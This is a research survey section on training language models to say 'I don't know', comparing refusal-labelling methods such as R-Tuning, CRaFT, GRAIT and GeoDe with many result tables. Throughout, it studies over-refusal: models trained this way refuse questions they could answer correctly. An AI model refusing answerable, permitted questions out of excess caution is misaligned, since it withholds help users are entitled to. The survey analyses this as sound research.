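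Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, varied the number of refusals without changing the labelling rule. They added between 20 and 2,000 refusals to Alpaca, a general instruction set that had hardly any. The added refusals were all to questions that were ambiguous about time or concerned events after the model's training data ended. Adding 2,000 raised Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on TriviaQA questions from almost zero to about 15%, and adding as few as 200 also raised it.

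Adding contrast examples, which are answerable questions that resemble the refused ones, prevented the rise in refusals on TriviaQA. Each refusal was paired with a question about a dated event that the training data did cover, along with its answer. In another experiment, adding only 1,000 contrast examples to about 10,000 refusals of many kinds reduced refusals of similar but answerable questions from 31.8% to 18.2%.

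*FinRAG-12B* (2026) tests the share of refusal examples more finely, on a model that answers banking questions from retrieved documents. Its developers raised the share from 10% to 30% in steps of two points and found the best balance at 22%. Above 26%, the model too often refused when the documents contained the answer. The best share for closed-book questions may be quite different, but some of the effect of a higher knowledge threshold probably comes just from the larger share of refusal examples.

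### Labels borrowed from another model

Labelling takes a lot of computing, so reusing one model's labels for another would be convenient. Cheng and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat separately on labels from two models of similar size, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. They tested it each time against Llama's own labels.

| Source of labels | Right | Wrong | Justified refusals | Refusals of known questions | Accuracy on answered questions |
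|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 28.57% | 6.00% | 46.19% | 19.24% | 83% |
| Mistral | 18.35% | 3.31% | 50.65% | 27.68% | 85% |
| Baichuan2 | 8.85% | 1.71% | 53.07% | 36.37% | 84% |

When trained on Baichuan2's labels, Llama refused four-fifths of the questions it reliably knew. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the labels have to come from the model being trained. But they note that both borrowed sets contained many more refusals than Llama's own, which would make a model more reluctant to answer even if the labels described its own knowledge.

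Accuracy on answered questions partly indicates how much each cause contributed. If the larger share of refusals were the only cause, the model should have given up its least certain answers first. With Baichuan2's labels, it answered only about 11% of the questions, although Llama reliably knew 45%. If the model had a good signal of its own knowledge, it could have chosen that 11% from questions it was almost sure to get right, and its accuracy should have risen well above 83% instead of staying close to it.

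The extra refusals were almost as wasteful as random ones. Compared with training on Llama's own labels, training on Baichuan2's labels lost 4.6 right answers for each wrong answer it removed, and training on Mistral's lost 3.8. Refusing at random would have lost 4.8. Mismatched knowledge therefore probably did harm, and the extra refusals made it worse. Still, accuracy of 84% is far above the roughly 54% that the original model gets when it answers everything, so the borrowed labels did carry useful information, as different models tend to fail on many of the same obscure questions.

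A third possible cause is that the responses to known questions presumably also came from Mistral or Baichuan2, so some would have contained facts that Llama didn't know. One could measure the effect of the proportion of refusals by removing refusals from the borrowed sets until the proportion matched that in Llama's own set. Without that comparison, we can't tell precisely how much of the loss of 10 to 20 points came from each cause.

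### Which facts to keep and which to relabel

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the best known facts make the best training examples by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on sets of equal size, each containing facts of a single grade. They paired every question with its correct answer and used no refusals. The table gives the percentage of right answers at the early peak, for the whole test and for three of the four grades.

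| Training facts | Whole test | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 |

Training on MaybeKnown facts, which the starting model answered correctly with some prompts but not others, gave the best result, 3.1 points above training on HighlyKnown facts. Most of the gain came from MaybeKnown test questions. The two trained models did almost equally well on HighlyKnown questions.

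The loss function may explain this. If the model gives the right token a probability *p*, training raises that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. The increase is 25 times as large for a fact with *p* = 0.5 as for one with *p* = 0.98. The model therefore learns little from facts it already produces reliably, and more from facts where it also gives a wrong answer substantial probability. Training on these less certain facts apparently also makes it better at choosing the right answer for other facts. Unknown facts produce even larger increases, but the weights contain no link between question and answer for training to strengthen.

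The natural mixture did equally well at first, so a training set doesn't have to consist entirely of MaybeKnown facts, as long as it includes some. But after 50 epochs, the mixture had fallen to 41.8% while the MaybeKnown set was still at 43.2%.

A ten-out-of-ten rule keeps answers only for facts the model produces reliably, and replaces the answers to many facts that resemble the MaybeKnown ones with "I don't know". This probably removes the most useful practice at answering while adding refusals. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this in their relabelling experiment by using refusals only for Unknown facts. Some later methods discard borderline questions.

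The choice of unknown facts also matters. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* divides hallucinations into associated ones, which draw on real associations with the subject, and unassociated ones, which don't. For example, a model makes an associated error if it names Belmopan, the capital of Belize, as the capital of Belize's Toledo District. When the training set included refusals only for questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, the model refused just 28% of the questions that produced associated ones. Training on refusals for associated hallucinations instead raised this only to 33%. These errors seem to lack a common internal pattern that the model could learn to connect with a refusal. Adding more obscure subjects to the training set may therefore do little to reduce mistakes about familiar ones.

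### Stating a degree of confidence

The plain method treats a question the model gets right once in ten attempts the same as one it always gets right. Yang and colleagues tried three alternatives that use the number of right answers. Two put the model's confidence before the answer, one as a percentage and the other in words, ranging from "I'm really not sure about this, but" to "I'm absolutely certain that". The third, Multisample, trains on all ten samples, replacing the wrong answers with refusals.

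They used 8,000 TriviaQA questions and a threshold of 0.1. The scores below are percentages for Llama 2 13B Chat. Prudence measures wanted refusals, and over-conservativeness measures unwanted ones.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Overall correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Training on true answers | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 71.5 |
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
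| Plain refusals | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence as a percentage | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| Confidence in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

Training the model to state its confidence in words looks like the best compromise. Compared with training on plain refusals, it raised prudence by 11 points, barely increased over-conservativeness, and produced slightly more right answers. The comparison is fairly clean because the two training sets put refusals on the same questions and differed only in their responses to known questions. Learning to grade its confidence in those answers seems to have helped the model decide when to refuse.

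Multisample has the highest honesty score, but it refused about 12% of all test questions despite having previously answered them correctly, compared with about 7% for plain refusals. Its training set also had ten times as many examples and almost certainly a larger share of refusals. Only about a quarter of the 8,000 questions were unknown at a threshold of 0.1, but Multisample also adds refusals for every known question that the model sometimes got wrong. The larger share of refusals alone may explain some of its extra prudence.

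Confidence in words also beat prompting on the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Its honesty scores were 72.3 and 71.3, and it lowered the share of right answers by only about one point in each case. The change in accuracy varied more among other chat models. Baichuan2 7B fell from 58.9% right to 51.2%, while Qwen 7B rose from 44.4% to 49.6%.

Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the stated confidence was accurate, so an answer that begins "I'm about 90% confident" may not be right nine times in ten. The training data paired even the least confident phrases with correct answers, as in Zhang and colleagues' padding design.

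### Adjusting caution after training

The choices so far fix the model's caution when it is trained, but a quiz app and a medical reference service may want different levels. Cheng and colleagues made the level part of the prompt. They combined the ten training sets made with different thresholds and put a sentence before each question stating the model's "knowledge expression confidence level", defined as

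confidence level = 1.1 − knowledge threshold

An eleventh set had a confidence level of 0 and contained only refusals. If the model correctly named the dwarf Gimli in three of ten samples for a question, its training answer would be "Gimli" at levels 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and a refusal at every lower level. A user who can tolerate few mistakes would set the level to 0.1, which matches the ten-out-of-ten rule.

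On TriviaQA, this model answered 27.4% of the questions correctly and made justified refusals on 48.6%. The model trained with a single threshold of 1.0 answered 28.6% correctly and made justified refusals on 46.2%. The results were similar at other thresholds, so one adjustable model can replace ten separate ones with little loss in performance. The drawback is that each question appears in the training data eleven times.

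Controlling refusals through an instruction in the prompt can also make the model depend on that instruction. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an extreme case. Half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and the other half didn't. When no test prompt included the instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The researchers recommend including the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer puts before every conversation. The finding may not apply to Cheng and colleagues' method, in which every training prompt states a level, but leaving the level out of the prompt would still be unwise.

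Jain and colleagues let the developer set the level without changing the prompt. During training, they put a special token at the start of every response, one for refusals and another for answers. The trained model gives the refusal token a probability before it writes anything else. The developer chooses a threshold T, and the program starts the response with the refusal token whenever

P(refusal token | prompt) > T

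Lowering T makes the model more cautious. The developer can try many values of T on a set of test questions without retraining and pick the one that gives the best balance.

They tested this on 1,000 requests that the model should decline, for several different reasons, and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Adding the tokens to the training data, without setting a threshold, reduced needless refusals (those of answerable requests) from 18.2% to 13.3%. Setting the threshold T to 0.1 increased justified refusals but raised needless refusals to 22.8%. With a separate token for each of five reasons to refuse, they could lower the threshold just for the two categories with the fewest refusals. Refusals in those categories rose from about 85% to 90% in one and 94% in the other, while needless refusals stayed at about 12%.

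The token doesn't completely determine the response, since the model still refused in 46 of 323 cases after the token for answers. The token's probability is also an unreliable estimate of how often the model will refuse. The two differed by 27 percentage points on average, or 23 after a simple correction. A developer therefore can't set the threshold T directly from the confidence target in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, and has to try values on real questions instead. Jain and colleagues also chose the refusals by type of request, not by testing what the model knew, so their results don't show how well the token would separate known facts from unknown ones.

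### Which examples teach the model to refuse?

Ordinary fine-tuning sets contain many examples that might affect refusals without anyone having intended it. Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), tried to find them in a set of 64,000 general instructions. They used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight of one training example would change the model's behaviour. The influence of example *z* is

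I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, and *f* measures the probability the model gives to suitable refusals on 300 separate questions. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the direction of weight change that increases the loss on example *z*, and ∇f(θ) is the direction that makes refusals more probable. H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight in training will increase refusals.

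One high-scoring example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal explaining that she is fictional. In a low-scoring example, the question was whether two obscure pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response was a confident comparison.

For each of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest. They retrained the model after deleting one of these groups, doubling its weight, or replacing its responses with refusals. They did the same with randomly chosen examples.

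Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Replacing the responses worked much better. In the largest model, OLMo2-7B, replacing the responses in the lowest-scoring examples raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused from 46.9% to 63.3%. Replacing them in the same number of random examples raised it only to 50.2%. Both replacements added about the same number of refusals to the training set, so this is good evidence that it matters which examples contain refusals, not only what share of them do.

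Influence functions describe tiny changes in an example's weight, so they may be poor at predicting the effect of a large one. Deletion also leaves tens of thousands of other examples in place, many of which probably train the same behavior. Rewriting an example changes the behavior it trains. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores after rewriting, the examples that had discouraged refusals now encouraged them. Rewriting more examples had a larger effect, while deleting or reweighting more of them showed no consistent trend.

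The model's judgement improved less than its refusals increased. In OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 77.0% to 67.7%, and the share of all questions handled correctly stayed at 70%. These figures imply that needless refusals rose from about 11% to about 24% of answerable questions, so the model added roughly one needless refusal for each additional justified one. Luo and colleagues point to the F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions refused with the share of refusals that were justified. It rose from 0.57 to 0.65, but a model that refused every question would have scored about 0.62.

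The rewriting made the model refuse only some kinds of questions more often. The gains were largest on questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise, the two kinds used to calculate the scores. On questions that left out necessary context, training on the selected examples often worked less well than training on random ones.

Scores calculated with the smallest model also picked out useful examples for the other three, which could save a good deal of computing. *GRAIT* (2025) had already used gradients to select examples for refusal training, starting from known and unknown questions. Luo and colleagues didn't check which facts each model knew, and most of the questions their models were supposed to refuse were ones nobody could answer. It is still unclear whether influence scores can find the best unknown facts to relabel.

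### Gains and costs

| Choice | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher knowledge threshold | More refusals of questions the model would get wrong | Fewer right answers, and less practice on half-known facts |
| Larger share of refusals | More refusals without changing the labelling rule | Needless refusals, even on unrelated trivia |
| Answerable contrast examples | Fewer needless refusals | Extra questions to write, and slightly fewer justified refusals in some categories |
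| Labels from another model | Less computing for labelling | 10 to 20 points of right answers for Llama 2 7B |
| MaybeKnown facts among the answers | Accuracy of 43.6%, against 40.5% with HighlyKnown facts only | More careful labelling; tested only without refusals |
| Confidence in words | Better-placed refusals with almost no loss of right answers | Stated confidence that may be inaccurate |
| Ten examples per question (Multisample) | The highest honesty score of Yang and colleagues' methods | Ten times as many examples and more refusals of known questions |
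| Confidence level in the prompt | One model for many levels of caution | Eleven labelled copies of each question, and possible dependence on the prompt |
| Refusal token | Caution that developers can adjust without retraining | A threshold to set by trial, and more needless refusals when it is low |
| Refusals on the most influential examples | A much larger effect than the same number placed at random | Costly influence scores, and about one needless refusal for each justified one in OLMo2-7B |

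## Why does the trained model refuse questions it could answer?

A model with only a rough signal of what it knows will refuse some questions it could have answered, however carefully developers choose its training set. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual way of labelling makes this worse because it gives opposite labels to questions that the model represents in almost the same way, and because it fixes the labels before training, which changes what the model can answer. Their method, CRaFT, and two later methods leave out the questions most likely to cause these problems.

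### Similar questions with opposite labels

A language model turns each question into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Zhu and colleagues took the representations of MMLU questions from the last layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct and plotted them in two dimensions. Known and unknown questions overlapped across much of the plot. Plain relabelling may therefore assign "I don't know" to one question while a near neighbour keeps its answer. Zhu and colleagues call this a static conflict. If the model can't separate the two questions, it may refuse both.

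They measure the problem with a conflict rate. For each question relabelled "I don't know", they find the known question with the most similar representation. The conflict rate is the share of these relabelled questions whose highest similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.97 out of 1. The rate also depends on the number of known questions, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a close match.

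Two multiple-choice questions can get opposite labels even when their representations are nearly the same. The last representation determines the probabilities of A, B, C and D, so these are also nearly the same for both questions. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 60% for both, but the right answer is B for one and C for the other. The first counts as known and the second as unknown, although the model's certainty is the same. Zhu and colleagues therefore selected questions by certainty as well as correctness, which lowered the conflict rate.

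It is less clear why a conflict leads to a refusal rather than an answer. The mix of examples might make the model favor refusal, since the refusal training sets contain four refusals for every answer.

### Labels that go out of date

The second proposed cause is that the model may be unable to answer a question when researchers label it but able to answer it a few hundred training steps later. The target response is still "I don't know", so training then pushes the model to refuse a question it can answer. Zhu and colleagues call this a dynamic conflict.

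They looked for it by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 1,000 MMLU questions that the model already answered correctly and with high certainty, a step they call rehearsal training. They then retested the model on the whole set. Correctness improved on 3,571 (69%) of the 5,175 questions where it had started below 0.5.

This figure overstates the problem. On MMLU, correctness is the probability the model gives the right letter, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counts as an improvement. Random changes would therefore improve about half of the questions. Among the 8,867 questions that started at 0.5 or higher, only 1,169 (13%) improved. Rehearsal may have made the model less certain in general, which would raise low probabilities and lower high ones without making many more questions known.

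On TriviaQA, correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right. The same amount of rehearsal improved it on only 5,034 of 42,457 questions (12%), and some of those would have improved by chance if sampled again without rehearsal. Rehearsal on 8,000 questions raised the figure to 23%, so some labels do go out of date, but apparently much less often on open questions than the MMLU result suggests.

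### How CRaFT chooses its examples

For each question, CRaFT measures correctness, certainty, and the change in correctness during rehearsal. On MMLU, certainty is high when the model puts most of its probability on one answer letter. On open questions, certainty is the average similarity in meaning between the ten sampled answers.

Questions above a correctness threshold are candidates for keeping their answers. Those below it are candidates for "I don't know", but CRaFT discards any whose correctness improved during rehearsal. It then keeps the most certain of the known candidates and the least certain of the unknown ones. The final sets contain 1,000 answers and 4,000 refusals for MMLU, and 2,000 and 8,000 for TriviaQA.

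A Llama 2 model correctly answered the question about the dwarf in *The Lord of the Rings* three times out of ten, so with a threshold of 0.5 the question would be a candidate for refusal. If the model named Gimli six times after rehearsal, CRaFT would discard the question. If it named him three times or fewer, CRaFT would keep the question, but would be likely to include it in the final set only if the wrong answers varied. A model that always gave the same wrong name would be too certain, so CRaFT provides few examples of refusing when the model is confidently wrong.

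Zhu and colleagues describe the rehearsal rule in two ways. Their algorithm keeps an unknown question only if its correctness fell, but according to a figure caption, questions whose correctness stayed the same are kept too. On TriviaQA, correctness can't fall for a question that the model failed in all ten samples, so the algorithm's stricter rule would discard the clearest unknown questions.

### A better score with more refusals

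The table shows percentages for Llama 3 8B on MMLU. The last column is the Truthful Helpfulness Score.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction to refuse, no fine-tuning | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 15.6 |
| Plain relabelling | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 20.4 |
| Rehearsal filter only | 62.1 | 18.4 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Certainty filter only | 57.5 | 15.3 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
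| CRaFT (both filters) | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 34.0 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a way to reduce over-refusal, but it refuses far more than plain relabelling does. Wrong answers fall by 12.0 percentage points and right answers by 10.6. If both models would do equally well when made to answer everything, nearly half of the extra refusals replaced right answers, so over-refusal in the ordinary sense went up. The score still improves because it deducts about two points for each wrong answer. With a deduction of one point, CRaFT would lead by only 43.7 to 42.3.

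CRaFT also gave fewer right answers than plain relabelling in the other three comparisons (Llama 2 7B on both tests and Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA). Those drops were smaller, at 0.6 to 2.8 points, and wrong answers fell by 2.3 to 5.4 points.

These results also count against the proposed causes. If outdated labels made the model refuse too much, removing them should bring back right answers, but the rehearsal filter alone lowered right answers in all four comparisons, by 1.8 to 6.1 points. The certainty filter raised right answers on TriviaQA, from 41.3% to 45.2% for Llama 2 and from 45.4% to 49.1% for Llama 3, which fits the idea that conflicting neighbours cause over-refusal, although wrong answers rose too. On MMLU, the same filter nearly doubled Llama 3's refusals, so the conflicts seem to have been reducing refusals there.

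The instruction in the prompt is a more obvious cause. Telling the starting model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know cut its right answers from 66.8% to 50.0% without any fine-tuning, and all the fine-tuned models were tested with the same instruction. Compared with the starting model given that instruction, CRaFT produced slightly more right answers and 7.4 points fewer wrong ones. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) finds a similar effect when a question offers "Unknown" as an option. It conservatively estimates that about 32% of those refusals were on questions the model could answer. Instruction tuning raised both accuracy and needless refusals, so some over-refusal may be present before any training data is relabeled.

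The Refusal Index of Pan and colleagues could show whether CRaFT chooses its refusals better or just refuses more, but calculating it requires answers to the questions that the models refused, so the result depends on what we assume about those answers. If they would be as accurate as the starting model's, the index is about 0.67 for plain relabelling and 0.69 for CRaFT, which is practically no difference. If they would be as accurate as those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model, which got 69.5% right, the index is about 0.47 for plain relabelling and 0.63 for CRaFT, a clear improvement.

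Evidence from other models suggests that this kind of training makes a model more reluctant to answer in general, rather than better at recognising what it doesn't know. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested three models fine-tuned to admit missing knowledge, using questions about the game *Minecraft* and documents retrieved from its wiki. Some questions concerned features added after the documents' cut-off date. Trust-Align 3B admitted that it lacked the answer to 89.3% of these, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the questions that the documents could answer. All three models refused more often but gave fewer right answers, which left them at or near the best trade-off between the two that other models had already reached.

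### Why refusals spread

Several of the same researchers later developed *GRAIT*, which selects examples by their gradients. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also reduces the loss on the other. The method scores each unknown question *x* by

I_ref(x) = g(x) · ḡ_unknown

where g(x) is the gradient for teaching the model to answer *x* with "I don't know", and ḡ_unknown is the average of such gradients over all the unknown questions. A high score means that a refusal on *x* also teaches refusals on unknown questions in general. The method keeps the questions with the highest scores.

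A second score penalises refusals that spread to known questions:

I_sta(x) = g(x) · (ḡ_unknown − ḡ_known)

Here ḡ_known is the average gradient for teaching refusals on known questions. Training weights each selected refusal in proportion to exp(I_sta/τ), with τ = 0.05, so refusals more specific to unknown questions count more.

Unknown examples that are good at teaching the model to refuse what it doesn't know are usually also good at teaching it to refuse what it does know. Across these examples, the influence on unknown questions and the influence on known ones had a correlation of 0.886. This seems a more direct explanation of over-refusal than either kind of conflict, because "I don't know" is the same response to every question, and raising its probability for one question tends to raise it for others. *GRAIT* concludes that training of this kind can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate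 it.

Refusals learned for other reasons may spread in the same way. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models trained to refuse harmful requests and then unknown questions lost a substantial share of their correct answers, but models trained in the opposite order kept them.

On MMLU, the gradient method moved Llama 3 8B's results further in the same direction as CRaFT, with 50.4% of answers right, 6.9% wrong and 42.7% refused. Without the weights, which were meant to reduce over-refusal, it got 49.6% right and 7.0% wrong, so they added only 0.8 points of correct answers. Luo and colleagues also found that reweighting had weak effects.

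The trade-off was much better on TriviaQA. Compared with plain relabelling in the same experiment, Llama 3 8B's right answers fell from 56.6% to 55.3%, while its wrong answers fell from 28.3% to 18.3%. (These experiments trained a small set of added weights, so the figures for plain relabelling differ from Zhu and colleagues' earlier ones.) The gain over the untrained model instructed to refuse was smaller, since that model already got 53.9% right and 20.8% wrong.

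### Training on the clearest quarter

In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal representations to decide which questions are clear enough to train on. In their method, GeoDe, they first ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and record whether each answer is right. They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the representation of a question whether the model will answer it correctly.

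The probe divides the space of representations with a flat boundary, or plane. The signed distance of a representation *x* from the plane is

d(x) = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

where *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns and ‖w‖ is the length of *w*. A positive distance means that the probe expects a right answer, and a negative one that it expects a wrong answer. In an invented example with two dimensions, let w = (3, 4) and b = −5. A question at (3, 2) has a distance of (9 + 8 − 5)/5 = 2.4 and is clearly on the known side. One at (1, 0.6) has a distance of 0.08, and the probe can hardly tell which side it belongs on.

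GeoDe applies the probe to the remaining 77,622 training questions and keeps the quarter farthest from the plane. Questions on the known side keep the dataset's answer, and those on the other side get "I don't know". The label comes from the probe, whether or not the model answered that question correctly. This should fix some labels that lucky guesses or grading errors would have made wrong, provided the probe is right more often than the single answer it overrides. It usually is for questions far from the plane. For the tenth of questions nearest the plane, the probe's AUROC for separating known from unknown fell below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

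An and colleagues evaluate models with a reliability score from 0 to 100, the harmonic mean of an answer score and a refusal score. The answer score falls when the model answers any question wrongly or refuses one it previously got right. The refusal score rises when the model refuses more of the unknown questions and falls when it refuses known ones. R-Tuning in this table means plain relabelling of randomly chosen questions.

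| Test | Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning | Qwen3 8B, GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 64.0 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 63.5 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 | 30.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

GeoDe scored higher in all eight comparisons, although it used only TriviaQA for training. A second version, in which the probe reads the representation after the model has answered, did slightly better on SciQ and SimpleQA and slightly worse on the other two. On TriviaQA, both parts of the score improved, with Llama 3's answer score rising from 77.3 to 80.9 and its refusal score from 71.6 to 73.7. Extra caution alone usually raises one score and lowers the other, so this is better evidence of better selection of which questions to refuse than the MMLU results for CRaFT.

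Llama 3 originally got only 6.8% of SimpleQA right, so a model that refused every question would get a refusal score of about 96.5. R-Tuning got 96.1. GeoDe's refusal score was slightly lower, at 94.8, and its gain came from the answer score, which rose from 14.6 to 18.4. That gain depends on roughly 300 known questions out of 4,326. Qwen3's refusal score rose from 63.6 to 67.3, which means it refused only about half of the questions it didn't know.

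An and colleagues also applied the same method to smaller models. Reliability rose on all four tests for Qwen3 4B, and on three of the four for Qwen3 1.7B, where it fell slightly on Natural Questions. They did not test any model with more than 8 billion parameters.

In another test, the models received documents that contained the right answer. The version of GeoDe that reads the representation after the answer got 55.8% right and 9.2% wrong, compared with 61.0% and 11.8% for R-Tuning, so it lost two right answers for each wrong one it removed. When the documents also included misleading passages, it was better on both counts, with 53.4% right and 13.0% wrong against 50.4% and 15.3%. The probe can still fail on misleading passages. For a question about who Anakin Skywalker was, the probe's confidence fell from 98% to 59% after the model read a passage about the actor Jake Lloyd, but it stayed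 above 50%, and the model answered "Jake Lloyd".

GeoDe's largest gain on unanswerable questions was with Qwen3, whose refusals of questions about invented entities rose from 78.2% to 94.5%. Qwen3's refusals of questions with a false premise hardly changed (67.5% and 67.6%). Llama 3 already refused more than 90% of both kinds after plain relabelling. These tests contain no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

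### Should half-known facts go?

All three methods avoid facts that the model produces with only some prompts, but Gekhman and colleagues got their best accuracy by training on such facts.

An and colleagues give the most direct evidence for leaving out questions near the plane. They trained Qwen3 8B on equal-sized sets of questions at different distances from it. Reliability on TriviaQA was 73.2 after training on the nearest quarter of the questions, 74.6 on a middle quarter and 77.6 on the farthest. Keeping half or three-quarters of the questions lowered reliability to about 75.5, and keeping only a sixteenth lowered it to 68.1, probably because too little data remained.

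The probe may not be essential. Keeping only questions that the model answered correctly all ten times or wrongly all ten times gave a reliability of 76.2, higher than plain relabelling and GeoDe's after-answer version, which scored 75.6. Most of the benefit may therefore come from discarding unclear questions by any reasonable method. But this kind of filter removes both the half-known facts that would have kept their answers and those that would have become refusals, so we can't tell from this result which group causes the damage.

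An experiment in *GRAIT* kept the method for selecting refusals and changed only the known questions, all of which had a starting correctness of at least 0.5. The results are percentages for Llama 3 8B on MMLU.

| Known questions in the training set | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correctness | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 |
| Random | 61.4 | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| Lowest correctness | 64.0 | 25.3 | 10.7 |

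Training on barely known questions produced the most right answers, as expected from Gekhman and colleagues' result, but also the most wrong ones. The paper suggests that these questions resemble the ones the model is trained to refuse, and that training it to answer them weakens its tendency to refuse. If so, similar questions with opposite targets cause too few refusals here, whereas Zhu and colleagues proposed that they cause too many. The choice of known questions also appears to matter more than the gradients. With randomly chosen known questions, the method's Truthful Helpfulness Score was 20.0, no better than the 20.4 of plain relabelling.

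The two findings are compatible because they concern different goals. Gekhman and colleagues' training sets contained no refusals for half-known answers to conflict with, and only right answers counted toward the score. A developer who wants selective refusals also has to weigh the extra right answers against the extra wrong ones. MMLU is a poor test of this trade-off because lucky guesses on its multiple-choice questions can look like half-known facts.

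A better experiment would use open questions and several samples per question. It would compare three training sets with the same number of answers. The first two sets would contain the same refusals, all on questions that the model failed every time. In the first set, all the answers would be to well-known questions. In the second, half of them would be to half-known questions, which the model gets right about half the time. The third set would use the same answers as the first but replace some of the refusals with refusals on half-known questions, to test whether those refusals cause over-refusal.

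The researchers would then adjust each model's threshold for refusing until all three attempted the same share of test questions, and in a second run make them answer the questions they had refused. If the model trained with half-known facts gave more right answers at the same answer rate, CRaFT, GRAIT and GeoDe would be discarding useful training examples. If it gave the same number or fewer, its apparent advantage would come only from refusing less often, and developers could leave those facts out.

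## Does the habit carry over to other subjects and other kinds of question?

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" on one set of questions also does so on others, but it gets worse at choosing which questions to refuse. It may refuse far more questions that it knows the answer to, or too few that it doesn't. It refuses almost every question that has no answer, but a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the usual tests of this.

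### New kinds of fact

Zhang and colleagues divided ParaRel into 31 domains, trained on questions from 15 of them and tested on 13,974 questions from the other 16. With the replacement design, LLaMA-7B attempted 28.1% of the test questions and got 69.5% of those right, so it answered 19.5% of all the test questions correctly and 8.6% incorrectly. After ordinary fine-tuning, it got 43.4% right and 56.6% wrong. Relabelling is therefore worthwhile on these questions if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. In the training domains the threshold was higher, at 0.86, mainly because the ordinary model was wrong less often there.

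Comparing the trained model with the starting model shows more clearly how well the trained model chose which questions to refuse. Zhang and colleagues report how often the starting model was right on the questions that the trained model attempted. From this we can work out what share of the starting model's right and wrong answers became refusals.

| Model | Right answers refused: training domains | Right answers refused: new domains | Wrong answers refused: training domains | Wrong answers refused: new domains |
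|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 12% | 37% | 80% | 69% |
| LLaMA-7B | 16% | 49% | 80% | 84% |
| LLaMA-13B | 17% | 40% | 84% | 86% |

The two larger models withheld as many wrong answers as before, but they also withheld two to three times as many right ones. Their refusals were still selective, but much less so.

On MMLU, new subjects made little difference. In the training subjects, LLaMA-13B refused 43% of the questions it had earlier answered correctly and 68% of those it had answered incorrectly, compared with 37% and 65% in new subjects. Every MMLU question has four options and a letter for an answer. A new ParaRel domain may require a type of answer the model never gave in training, which could explain why the habit transferred less well there.

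Results in the training domains are a poor guide to results outside them. Zhang and colleagues' compromise method trains partly on whichever has the smaller loss, the answer or the refusal. In the training domains, LLaMA-7B performed almost the same with this method (41.6% of questions attempted, 85.8% of those right) as with plain replacement (44.1% and 86.0%). In the new domains, it attempted 49.2% of questions with the compromise method, compared with 28.1% with plain replacement. The compromise method got 27.3% of all questions in the new domains right and 21.9% wrong.

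The padding design, which adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after every answer, had mixed results. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised LLaMA-13B's average precision from 64.1 to 77.3 in the new ParaRel domains but lowered LLaMA-7B's from 78.1 to 74.6. In new MMLU subjects, it raised average precision by 10.0 points for LLaMA-13B and 2.3 for LLaMA-7B, but lowered it by 1.3 for the smallest model.

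### A general skill?

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that training on several tasks strengthens. As evidence, they trained models on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval. Models trained with "sure" and "unsure" labels had average precision 1.0 to 4.6 points higher than models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture.

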